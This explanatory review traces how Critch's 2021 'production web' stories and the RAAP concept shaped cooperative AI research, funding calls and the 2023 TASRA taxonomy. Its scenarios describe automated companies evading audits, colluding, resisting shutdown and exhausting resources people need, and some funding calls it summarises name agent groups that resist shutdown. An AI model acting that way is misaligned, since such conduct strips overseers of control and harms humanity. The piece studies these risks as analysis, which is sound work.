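# How the 2021 "production web" stories were taken up in cooperative AI and multi-agent risk research

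## The 2021 stories and what they asked researchers to do

The production web is an imaginary network of automated companies that supply one another with everything they need and can run without human input. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The post contains a handful of short stories, each ending in human extinction that nobody plans and no single company or machine causes. Critch wrote it for those researchers and hoped some of them would change what they worked on.

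Writers on the future of AI call a scenario multipolar if it has many powerful AI-enabled actors and no dominant one, and unipolar if it has a single superpower. Technical research has focused mostly on unipolar scenarios. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of risks that contains a rewritten version of the story, observed that most papers on such risks still dealt with one misaligned system, meaning a system that pursues something other than what people want from it.

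In economics, a principal is the person or body that delegates a task, and an agent is the person or thing that acts on the principal's behalf. In Critch's stories, company boards are the principals and their management software is the agent. Critch also uses "agent" more loosely, for any person, company or machine that carries out a step in a process.

### The first story

Critch labels the first version 1a, "management first". It opens with a newly published algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistant software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and personal relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that they can automate most of their own jobs by letting the software direct their staff, even in settling conflicts.

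The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes chief executives. Companies that hold back lose business until they automate too, though nobody orders them to. This is competitive pressure, the disadvantage an actor suffers if it does not do what its rivals do.

Companies that have automated almost everything close deals faster, handle more of them at once and negotiate more inventively, and a small economy develops among them. It includes materials, real estate, construction and utilities companies, along with "precision manufacturing" companies whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Critch later explained in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) that his diagram of the web shows the smallest set of industries that could remove people from the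 economy altogether, as both producers and consumers. One company in the web then develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

Oversight fails in several places. Each company aims, loosely speaking, to maximise production in its sector, but its real objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters that its developers tuned for good business practice early in the boom. The companies stop using banks because human-run payment systems are too slow, and they settle their accounts in digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. The courts offer no remedy either, since antitrust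 policy is guided by consumer welfare and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies no longer depend on people, so they don't need to satisfy their customers, and less and less of their activity benefits them. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

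Critch goes from a closed loop to exhausted farmland in two sentences, although the deaths depend on this step. Readers also challenged this step the most, and some doubted that companies whose software truly served its owners could ever reach that outcome.

In the variants, engineers lose their jobs before managers do (1b), banks automate themselves while countries with strict rules lose ground to laxer ones (1c), or software organisations that trade in a digital currency build a similar economy within about a year (1d). Critch varies the details to show that the ending does not depend on who takes which step, in what order or how fast.

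### Processes that do not depend on who carries them out

The versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, which tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps, even if some of them drop out. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route for the rest, and who is at the front may change several times on the way. Critch's practical lesson is that someone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. By analogy, aligning or shutting down one AI company may fail to stop a harmful process, and may even be harder than changing the structure that all the companies work within.

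Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, described it in more sociological terms in a comment signed tkgilbert. In the settings Gilbert has in mind, the roles people and firms occupy explain important decisions better than which particular people or firms occupy them. An analyst would therefore start with the structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether the regulated firms are likely to capture their regulator, and whether unions exist.

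Neither account is a formal definition. Critch sketches a more abstract version for readers who want to treat the process itself as an agent, though he advises against reading the stories that way. Such an agent's boundary would cut across the boundaries of its "host" agents, and it would tend to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them. Critch leaves open how much interference a process must survive to count as robust. For example, a group of eight will reach a restaurant without one of its members, but probably won't if five of them stop at a bar.

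Critch reasons that a robust process probably has some control loop that keeps it going, as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature by switching the heating on or off. In the economy, Critch argues, competitive pressure plays a similar role. Faster producers displace slower ones, and humans are among the slow. This happens whether companies automate management or engineering first, and whether banks automate themselves or automated rivals replace them. Someone who has identified the loop could therefore predict that machines will replace people, and could try to act on it, without knowing the route.

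The stories illustrate this claim but cannot support it, because Critch wrote all of them and gave them the same ending. Evidence for a control loop would have to show companies or countries leaving the path and competition then either bringing them back or pushing them aside. Story 1c imagines this happening to countries with strict regulation, which end up loosening it or becoming less important. Real economies may not behave so reliably. One reviewer on the forum, who has made everyone they mentor in alignment research study the post, still objected to its assumption that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. The reviewer pointed out that big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can revolt.

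Critch himself cites some contrary evidence, policy research reporting that competition has also produced races to the top and to the middle, depending on the industry. He also doesn't think all such processes are harmful, and endorses a proposal for competing providers of AI regulation as a robust process that would protect society. The strength and direction of the loop therefore seem to need studying industry by industry, but the stories don't encourage this because they describe a single pressure across the whole economy.

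### What Critch wanted from researchers

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published in November 2020, four months before the stories, Critch had urged researchers to look beyond the relation between one person and one AI system. He had not given them concrete scenarios of extinction, and the 2021 post was meant to supply some. It deliberately offers researchers a set of pointers rather than remedies. Under the heading "Problems before solutions", Critch argues that people should acknowledge a problem before they have a convincing answer to it, since bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to prevent them. He says he believes the problems are tractable but does not expect to persuade anyone of that in the post.

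The most definite of these is to mechanism design. Game theory usually studies how people will behave under given rules, while mechanism design looks for rules that would produce a desired outcome, even though the participants have their own interests and know things the designer does not. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays only the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, so the seller can find the buyer who values it most without having to trust anyone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2007) on that year's economics prize, which went to three founders of the theory, credits it with helping economists identify efficient trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and voting procedures.

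Critch argues that the structure of an interaction, more than the speed of the participants, makes a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) likely or unlikely, so preventing dangerous ones would mean choosing a better structure. He links this to the sociological idea of a field, an arena in which the surrounding structure explains what people do. In his summary, mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs.

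He does not address how such a mechanism would be enforced. The designer of an auction can normally make the bidders follow the rules, but in story 1c no government can do that to the companies, because any country that tries loses business to its neighbours. A mechanism against the production web would therefore have to give governments a reason to keep enforcing it. tkgilbert at least suggests a possible enforcer, arguing that the most likely path to multipolar failure is through particular market failures, and that these may call for new legal grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. This fits story 1a, where existing antitrust law fails because the goods are cheap.

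Critch also asks for work on the amount of competition. He distinguishes two kinds of intervention and calls both valuable and arguably necessary. The first changes the agents, making sure that all of them have strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humanity. The second changes the process by reducing the pressure to produce to "a more tolerable level" and introducing demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. He says this second kind requires someone to work out what level of pressure would be tolerable in a given domain of production, though he proposes no unit for measuring it. Someone must also work out what the people involved would have to see before they accepted that a new mechanism was more cooperative than the existing one.

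Critch also directs his readers to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own rewards or from a common one. Researchers in this area already see alliances, tragedies of the commons and even languages emerge from the interaction. Critch calls the field a promising place to begin thinking and learning, but does not claim that its results will be useful. This fits the scores he gave it in 2020. He rated it 6 out of 10 for educational value, because it lets researchers see for themselves how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well. For helpfulness to existential safety, on a scale he called entirely subjective, he gave it 2 out of 10, compared with 7 for computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions, under which he counted mechanism design.

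Critch gave the low score for helpfulness because he thought companies would most likely use advances in multi-agent learning to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. He thought even research on cooperation might help machines cooperate or collude with one another while shutting people out. The companies in the production web stories are very good at cooperating, so a paper that makes AI agents better at striking deals could cite the stories as its motivation and still make their outcome a little more likely.

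He hoped technical work could have a political effect. A government can more easily require something of AI companies once computer scientists have shown it is feasible. A company can dismiss a requirement as unreasonable if the necessary technique is ten years of research away, but less easily if the technique already exists. On this view, a useful answer to the production web would be to demonstrate a working method, for instance one that keeps fast automated trade accountable to people, well before any law demands it.

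Critch complains of a "near-disjointness" between researchers who think in technical terms about extinction from AI and those who think in technical terms about agent-agnostic phenomena. Among people worried about extinction, he writes, mostly those in the humanities and social sciences discovered and promoted risks of this kind, and they paid too little attention to how the technology could be implemented differently. He names one important work in the overlap, the 2020 agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by the governance researcher Allan Dafoe and DeepMind researchers with strong backgrounds in multi-agent learning, and he hopes for more like it.

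### Grades of uptake and the test for a research problem

The forum lists more than a hundred posts and comments that link to Critch's stories, including a fundraising appeal, several reading lists and the announcement of a contest for AI fables. This count measures attention, which is a poor guide to what researchers have built on the stories.

*Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) measured the difference in papers on natural language processing. Trained annotators sorted nearly 2,000 citations by purpose and by whether each was essential to understanding the new work or only positioned it in a wider discussion. Of 98 citations that served as motivation, 93% were positioning. Of 365 citations for the use of someone else's data or methods, 98% were essential. The sample comes from a different field, and the researchers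 looked for extra examples of the rarer kinds, so the counts don't show how common each kind is. Even so, the two groups differ widely, and authors who cite a work as their motivation could usually have written much the same paper without it.

For a story, as opposed to a method or a dataset, four grades of uptake are enough:

| Grade | What later authors do with the stories |
|---|---|
| Mention | They cite the stories as background or as a reason for concern, and their own work would stand without them |
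| Adaptation | They retell or alter the plot, or build a category of risk on it |
| Formal model | They put a step of the plot into mathematical terms, so that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions |
| Empirical test | They measure whether a step happens, in an experiment, a simulation or economic data |

The grades describe use and not merit. A formal model can be trivial, and a mention can sit in an excellent paper.

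All four require documentation, such as a citation or an author's own statement. Resemblance is not enough, because the idea is older than Critch's version of it. Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander with the 2016 term "ascended economy", for a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. He also says his fastest story strongly resembles Philip K. Dick's *Autofac*, which he had not read when he wrote the story. A later researcher could likewise have come up with companies like Critch's independently. A shared author is also weak evidence, since people work on more than one idea.

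Critch had reason to expect that it would be hard to draw a solvable problem from the stories. In his 2024 post, he recalls concluding around 2015 or 2016 that researchers would neglect multipolar risks even more than unipolar ones, because multipolar risks are harder to operationalise, or turn into something observable and measurable.

Research on single AI systems had faced a similar obstacle. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argued that discussing extreme scenarios with superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative and imprecise. It offered five problems "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments on each. One was avoiding side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase in its way. A designer might penalise the robot for the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state of the world, sᵢ, and the state at the start, s₀.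 The paper points out that the robot would then resist every change, including natural ones and those that other agents make. A better penalty would compare the future under the robot's actions with the future if it had stayed passive. Progress could mean that a penalty learned on one task, such as cleaning, also keeps a painting robot from damaging the furniture.

The example has the three features that make a research problem concrete: a measurable quantity, a claim that could be false, and a criterion for progress. The goal of reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level has none of these yet. It doesn't specify a scale for measuring competitive pressure, and until someone proposes a tolerable level for some industry, there is no claim that observations could disprove.

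The definition of a RAAP gives researchers more to test, because experiments can probe robustness and indifference to particular agents. Researchers could simulate a market of automated firms and measure the share of each firm's purchases that comes from other automated firms. They could then test the claim that this share keeps rising even after they remove a third of the firms or replace the software that runs them. Finding a trading rule that stops the rise with little loss of output would be progress. Critch's post contains no such experiment, and even a successful one would address only the closing of the loop. The exhaustion of farmland and water would need a separate testable claim.

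## Cooperative AI agendas before and after the stories

Cooperative AI studies how AI systems can help people and machines solve problems of cooperation. The field got its name and its first broad agenda shortly before Critch published the production web stories, so some of the work that looks most like a response to them was written earlier. In March 2021, Critch named *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* as a model of what he wanted, but the paper predates his stories. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) date its first draft to August 2019 and the current one to 15 December 2020.

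### The agendas of 2020

Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Most of the paper deals with four capabilities, which they illustrate with self-driving cars. A car needs understanding to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, and communication to warn the cars behind about debris. It needs commitment to cross several lanes of busy traffic, because a driver in the next lane may make room only if the car will keep moving through that lane. Institutions are norms or rules for a whole population of drivers, such as a congestion charge, or a navigation app that improves on the routes drivers would pick while giving each driver a reason to use it.

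Commitment bears most directly on the production web. Critch meant the stories to show a failure to bargain. Every board wishes the other boards would stop freeing their automated chief executives from human checks, but the boards never manage to agree to stop. A promise to keep the checks would do little unless rivals could rely on it. Institutions matter for the same reason, since a law or an industry norm could make companies keep such promises. In the stories, however, the companies move too fast for the institutions that are supposed to bind them.

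Better understanding and communication could help or harm, depending on who gains them. The companies in Critch's stories already negotiate with one another faster and more inventively than people can, and improving those skills would only speed up their trade. Board members and auditors, however, have no way to understand the companies.

The definition of the field raises a related difficulty. Dafoe and colleagues write that the problem of improving joint welfare is fairly unambiguous for a given situation and a given set of agents. A production web is then a success of cooperation unless the set includes the people outside the web as well as the automated companies. Their paper has a chapter on such downsides, including exclusion and collusion, and warns that skill at cooperating can be used to shut others out. Critch's stories are an extreme case of what it warns about. The paper's own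 examples are milder, mainly self-driving cars and preparation for pandemics, and it says that global problems as large as pandemics will not be the field's first concern.

They also want training environments that are learnable, measurable and hard enough to be interesting, and in which cooperative skills are crucial to success. The stories don't provide such environments. A researcher who wanted to train or test agents on a production web would first have to decide what the companies trade, what each one can observe and how to score the result for the people outside.

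An older agenda, Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in March 2020, a year before the stories. Clifton wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI. Its topics include mechanisms for peaceful bargaining and the credibility of threats and promises. These overlap with the failed bargain between Critch's boards, but Clifton worries about powerful systems that fight because they fail to reach agreement, while Critch's companies routinely make agreements with each other but fail to agree to slow down.

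### A game between nearly aligned agents

Dafoe and five co-authors published the next prominent statement of the field's aims, *Cooperative AI: Machines Must Learn to Find Common Ground*, in *Nature* on 4 May 2021 (the date given in the EA Forum's entry on the Cooperative AI Foundation). The paper is weak evidence about uptake of the stories because it appeared only weeks after Critch's post, and Dafoe and his co-authors had probably written most of it before they could have read the post. The same year, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a philanthropic funder, committed money to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has since become the field's main specialist funder.

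*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), which proposes an agenda for the game theory of highly advanced agents, does not cite the 2021 post, although it was published nearly two years after it. Its references do include Critch's 2019 paper on agents that can read each other's code, a 2022 paper on the same subject that he wrote with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, and his 2020 report with David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.

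Even so, they open with an example that fits the stories better than anything in the 2020 agendas. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and agent i chooses the quality qᵢ of its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality is q = min(q₁, q₂), which is all that people care about. Each agent's payoff is q plus a bonus, which is ε for the agent that chose the lower quality, ε/2 for each if they chose the same, and zero for the agent that chose the higher.

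Suppose that quality runs in whole numbers from 0 to 7 and that ε = 4. If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10 and the other gets 6. The other's best reply is to drop to 5, for 5 + 4 = 9. Each agent keeps gaining by undercutting the other by one step, until both provide quality 0 and get 2 each. This is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone, and Conitzer and Oesterheld say typical learning algorithms would end up there. Adding more levels of quality can bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to people's, in relative terms, without changing the result.

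If quality stands for the amount of human oversight each company keeps, the game looks a lot like the first production web story. No company wants oversight to vanish, but each gains a little by keeping slightly less than its rival. Conitzer and Oesterheld don't make this comparison, and their game lacks two important parts of the story. The same two players remain throughout, so the game can't show whether oversight would keep falling if other agents replaced them, as Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process requires. The players also don't supply each other with anything, so they don't form the closed loop of production in the story. The example supports a narrower point, that agents can be almost perfectly aligned individually and still produce a terrible result together.

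Several of the agenda's remedies would apply to automated companies. The best known is repetition. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, and that each values every round at γ times the one before, where γ is below 1. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ) and defecting now is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation holds when γ is at least 1/3.

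A company that fears going out of business next quarter puts little value on later profits, which amounts to a low γ. This gives competitive pressure a scale and a threshold, which Critch's "tolerable level" of pressure lacks. The threshold may also be sharp. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Catherine Moon and Conitzer (2015) in which players on a social network hear about defections from one another. As conditions in the model gradually change, the largest group able to sustain cooperation suddenly shrinks from everyone to no one. If industries behaved like this, a small increase in pressure could end restraint across a whole sector with little warning. However, nobody has calibrated the model to companies, and real firms rarely face a simple choice between cooperating and defecting.

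For contests that happen only once, the agenda suggests disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options, each to induce the other to continue. Companies might likewise take turns requiring human approval for kinds of decisions that their software had made without it. Each step would need verification before the next, but in the first story auditors have little to verify because the companies have switched to digital currencies.

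Another proposal targets trading strategies in automated markets that are profitable for the agent using them but damage the market as a whole, and that regulators can't detect in live trading. Regulators could run copies of the trading agents in a simulated exchange, where these strategies are easier to spot, and fine the offenders real money. An agent that can't tell which exchange it is in may then avoid such strategies because of the risk. The scheme works only if regulators can obtain the agents' software and collect the fines. In the version of the story where countries compete for automated companies, a government that insisted on access to the software or on payment of the fines would lose business.

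Conitzer and Oesterheld add in a footnote that people don't always want AI agents to cooperate. Firms are supposed to compete on price, for example, so pricing algorithms that learn to collude are a problem. Any remedy for the production web would have to help companies agree on restraint without helping them fix prices.

### What the Cooperative AI Foundation funds

The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Conitzer $500,000 to set up a laboratory for this kind of theory at Carnegie Mellon University. Its later calls for proposals show which other problems the field considers ready for work. Caltech's notice of the 2025 call lists eight research areas, of which the top priority is measuring the capabilities and tendencies that affect how well AI systems cooperate. In its guidelines, *Research Grants 2025*, the Foundation says that the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents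 with different objectives, and that it will generally not fund work on aligning one AI agent with one person.

Two of the eight areas are close to the subject of the production web stories. In one, *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, the Foundation asks when undesirable goals and capabilities emerge from a group of agents, how robust they are and how quickly they appear. It suggests comparing scenarios that differ in the "degree of competition", in how well the agents complement one another, or in their access to resources. These comparisons would come very close to testing a robust agent-agnostic process, but the Foundation doesn't mention that term or the stories, and its questions are general enough to have come from many sources.

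The second area, *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, covers self-interested agents. The Foundation will not fund methods that assume someone controls how every agent is designed, and it prefers techniques that still work when some agents don't adopt them. It encourages applicants in mechanism design to say what kind of real institution would act as the designer, a question Critch's post leaves open. It does not prioritize auctions and similarly narrow applications.

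A third area, *Collusion*, invites work on detecting and preventing unwanted cooperation between agents. Such work would matter for the later stages of the story, when the companies deal mainly with one another and people can no longer follow what they do.

Funded projects are a better guide to uptake than calls are, because money has gone to them. By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had described twelve grants, and by July 2025 it had added five more, with another four still to be published. None of the seventeen studies competitive pressure between firms, or an economy in which automated companies supply one another. Three come fairly close:

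| Grant | Amount | What it studies | Nearest part of the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, University of Michigan | $347,424 | How to measure cooperation among competing AI algorithms by its outcomes | Whether the companies' dealings serve anyone else |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner, University of Washington | $293,574 | Whether self-interested AI agents develop norms for sharing a common resource | The exhaustion of farmland and water |
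| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard University | $140,000 | How a "leader" that commits to a strategy first can bring others to cooperate, partly in economic environments | A regulator facing the companies |

These resemblances are loose. Problems such as overfishing are reason enough to study shared resources, and nothing in the summaries suggests that the stories prompted any of the three projects. The leader in the Harvard project can commit, which governments in the stories find hard to do.

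In June 2026 the Foundation joined a much larger programme with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for researchers worldwide. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers grants of up to $1 million for work on populations of agents deployed by many different actors. It credits three recent papers with inspiring the call, including the Foundation's own risk report, Hammond (2025), *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. It also lists earlier work going back to 1986, including the 2020 report by Critch and Krueger, Clifton's agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and the paper by Conitzer and Oesterheld. Critch's stories do not appear in this list, which ends with "among many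 others", or in the seven references for *The Science of Agent Networks*, one of the call's main themes.

The call nevertheless invites experiments that could test parts of the stories. The full agenda, which Schmidt Sciences published under the same title, emphasizes simulated environments where agents built on the most advanced models interact for long periods under economic constraints. The dangers it lists for study include groups of agents that resist being shut down, or that collectively accumulate resources and influence when no single agent would. It also invites work on circuit breakers and on limits to how fast agents may act. A speed limit would address the step in the first story where the companies abandon banks because human-run payments are too slow.

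*Out-of-Scope Topics*, a companion page to the call, excludes purely conceptual work, such as a project that only refines the concept of a robust agent-agnostic process. Work on a two-player game like the one above is eligible only if the applicants have a credible way to extend the result to realistic agents. The page treats concentration of power as a separate agenda, outside the call. Work that mainly improves agents' capabilities, including their general ability to cooperate, needs a clear safety motivation. This last rule would have answered part of Critch's 2020 complaint that research on cooperation might mostly help machines cooperate with one another at people's expense.

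Applications closed in August 2026, and the Foundation planned to notify applicants in the autumn. Its list of posts up to September contains no awards from the call, so it is not yet known whether any project on an automated economy will be funded. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduces fourteen fellows, chosen from 240 applicants. Their interests, which hint at what younger researchers want to study, include collusion, covert coordination and building consensus. One has simulated ecosystems of more than 60,000 agents, but none of the fellows mentions automated firms.

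The Foundation shares one of Critch's premises. In its announcement of a June seminar in the series *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2025), it predicts that the competitive advantages of autonomous agents will drive their adoption. Many economists would have predicted the same without reading the stories, so this resemblance does not count as uptake.

### A large but shallow following on the forums

On LessWrong and its sister sites the stories had a much more visible afterlife. A stored copy of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* lists 137 entries that link to it, of which 27 are comments and 110 are posts. Many authors published the same post on two sites, and without these duplicates 90 posts remain. Their titles suggest a rough division:

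| Kind of post | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on AI risk and alignment | 50 | *The self-unalignment problem*; *Intelligence or Evolution?* |
| Overviews, newsletters and reading lists | 13 | *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* |
| Fundraising, contests, fellowships and forum business | 13 | *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* |
| Scenarios and surveys of scenarios | 10 | *Threat Model Literature Review* |
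| Proposals and introductions on multi-agent work | 4 | *The need for multi-agent experiments* |

Some titles could go in more than one row, but moving a few would not change the overall pattern. Forum writers mostly referred to the stories in arguments about AI risk or shared them with newcomers. Only about one post in twenty was mainly about multi-agent research.

One of the two fundraising appeals came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the group behind Clifton's agenda, in December 2022. The group already had an older programme of its own on cooperation and conflict. The link in its appeal shows that it had at least noticed the stories, but not that it changed what it worked on.

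The stories also have an indirect connection to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The 90 posts that link to the stories include the December 2021 announcement of PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers who study intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems. The Foundation later began to support a cooperative AI track in that fellowship, as it describes in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. In that track, Aron Vallinder studied how norms of cooperation evolve among language model agents that play economic games. His mentor was Edward Hughes, who co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. This connection shows that the two communities overlap, but not that the stories shaped Vallinder's project, which was on a different topic.

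Of the 90 posts, 51 appeared in 2022 and 2023 and only 21 since the start of 2024, so interest in the stories on the forums was already falling when the Foundation invited work on emergent goals and degrees of competition in 2025. One linking post, Critch's list of research areas from November 2020, predates the stories, and he evidently added the link later.

The warmest review came from the alignment mentor who objected to the stories' assumption of efficient markets. The mentor found most AI doom scenarios unconvincing but called this post one of the most important ever written on the subject. The mentor valued it for showing that a catastrophe doesn't require an agent that takes over the world, a point LessWrong readers easily miss. The mentor saw the same insight in earlier work by the engineer Eric Drexler, but thought it had gone unnoticed because Drexler's report was unreadable, and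 so planned to keep assigning Critch's post to mentees.

Someone replying to the review accepts that the post is well written and establishes that important problems unrelated to agency exist, but thinks the biggest problems are about agency and calls the post "a distraction from them". The reviewer and the replier agree that structural risks exist but disagree about how much attention they deserve. The stories can't settle this because they include no estimate of how likely any of their steps is. To make a better argument, either side would have to show how much of the danger remains once each company's software faithfully serves its owners.

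## The 2023 taxonomy that rewrote the story

In June 2023, Critch published a new version of the production web story in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks he wrote with Stuart Russell, another Berkeley computer scientist. *TASRA* was for a wider audience than the 2021 post, which was for researchers who already worried about extinction. It opens with AI regulation in China, Europe and the United States, and with a public statement on extinction risk that leading scientists and executives had signed a few weeks earlier.

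Russell co-wrote the paper, although his 2019 book *Human Compatible* had used one person and one machine as a model for humanity and its machines. Critch and Russell call this view insufficient, since safety requires analysing risks at many scales of organisation at once. Russell may have been close to this position already, as Critch reported in 2021 that Russell thought a whole technological society would have to solve the problem of learning what people want.

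### A decision tree about accountability

The taxonomy borrows its form from fault tree analysis, a method in safety engineering. An engineer puts the failure to be avoided at the root of a tree and asks a question at each branch. If the answers at every branch cover all the possibilities, the ends of the branches cover every way the failure can happen. Critch and Russell put harm to a whole society from AI at the root, and ask five questions about the people who made the technology:

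| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2, "bigger than expected", such as a leak from a laboratory |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3, "worse than expected", such as a popular product that creates problems and partly solves them only for its users |
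| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4, willful indifference, such as pollution in the pursuit of profit |
| Are they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5, criminal weaponization (if yes, Type 6, state weaponization) |

Critch and Russell admit that making a taxonomy exhaustive is easy and proves little. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every case but be useless. In their view, a taxonomy is worthwhile only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

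Type 1 is the part of this taxonomy that could reveal something new, because the other types all depend on what the creators expected or intended. Groups that built the systems involved for different purposes may have no shared intention. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that a system's creators always share an intention. Their real-world example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many firms together cut the value of American shares by over a trillion dollars within minutes.

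Two invented stories follow. In the first, *Self-Fulfilling Pessimism*, employers use a free algorithm to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past convicts can't find work, and some start to steal. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and news of the arrests makes the next predictions worse. The employers, the police and the developers all contribute to this cycle, though none of them planned it. Critch and Russell then claim that all of humanity could lose power in a similar way, and tell the second story, the production web, to show how.

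The arrest story is much easier to investigate than the production web story. Social scientists already measure every link in its feedback loop, and Critch and Russell cite an economic study for the link between unemployment and crime. They cite no such study for any link in the production web story itself.

### What changed between the two versions

The paper calls the production web Story 1b, which is easy to confuse with version 1b of 2021, where engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Story 1b follows the first version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the one that begins with management software, and repeats several of its sentences almost word for word. The reference list includes neither the post nor the 2020 report by Critch and Krueger. The shared name and wording are enough to show that one text came from the other, but a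 reader of the paper has no way to trace the story back to the post.

| Part of the story | 2021, management first | 2023, Story 1b |
|---|---|---|
| What the management software recommends | More profitable decisions | More profitable decisions that also bring managers good publicity and networking opportunities |
| Engineering assistant | A company inside the web develops it | A company develops it before the web exists |
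| Loss of jobs | Most companies in the web replace all their workers | Almost all companies automate fully or fail, while average quality of life rises in almost every country |
| Industries in the web | Materials, real estate, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing | The same, plus freight and logistics |
| The companies' aim | "Maximizing production" | A mix of profitability, size, market share and social status |
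| Why audits fail | Digital currencies leave no paper trail | There are no records that people can easily read |
| Why the courts don't help | Antitrust policy looks to consumer welfare, and goods are cheap | No equivalent |
| Ending | Humans can no longer survive | People must decide when and how to stop the web, and extinction is one possible outcome |

The new aim makes the companies more believable. Few real firms try to maximise production for its own sake, but many executives want their firms to be large and admired as well as profitable. In the 2023 version, the software learns this mix of goals by imitating human business leaders' decisions. A researcher could partly test this by training software on executives' past decisions and measuring how much profit it would sacrifice for size or market share.

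The change also complicates the question that divided readers of the post, whether the danger would remain if each company's software faithfully served its owners. Shareholders may not care about their chief executive's social status, and if so, software that has learned to pursue it is already failing them. Someone who thinks better alignment would prevent the catastrophe can now point to this flaw, since there is no version of the revised story without it.

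The cuts remove two of the more specific causes. Without the digital currencies, the story no longer explains how the records became hard to read. Losing the antitrust argument matters more, because it was the one place where the story named an existing legal rule and gave a reason it would fail that a lawyer could have examined.

Critch and Russell are more careful about how the web becomes harmful. They describe a turning point that the characters can hardly perceive, and present the rest as one way events could go. The change is so gradual that people struggle to act together against it before it becomes irreversible. This is a sensible response to the doubts about the jump from a closed loop to exhausted farmland, but it doesn't resolve them. The farmland, water and oxygen still run out, now alongside a worsening climate, and the companies' reasons for using them up are no clearer.

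The new ending develops an idea from version 1c of the post, where some people ask governments to shut the web down and the governments find they can't without a civil war. In the 2023 version, the shutdown becomes the final problem. At best, people organise one and then live through decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, perhaps with famine. At worst, they fight a war against the companies or die out before they can mount a defence. Critch and Russell don't estimate how quickly the harm from stopping the web would grow as people came to depend on it, a question the original barely touched.

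The largest omission is the robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP). Neither the term nor its abbreviation appears in the paper. Critch's argument for the idea relied on several versions of the story, so it can't be made with only one.

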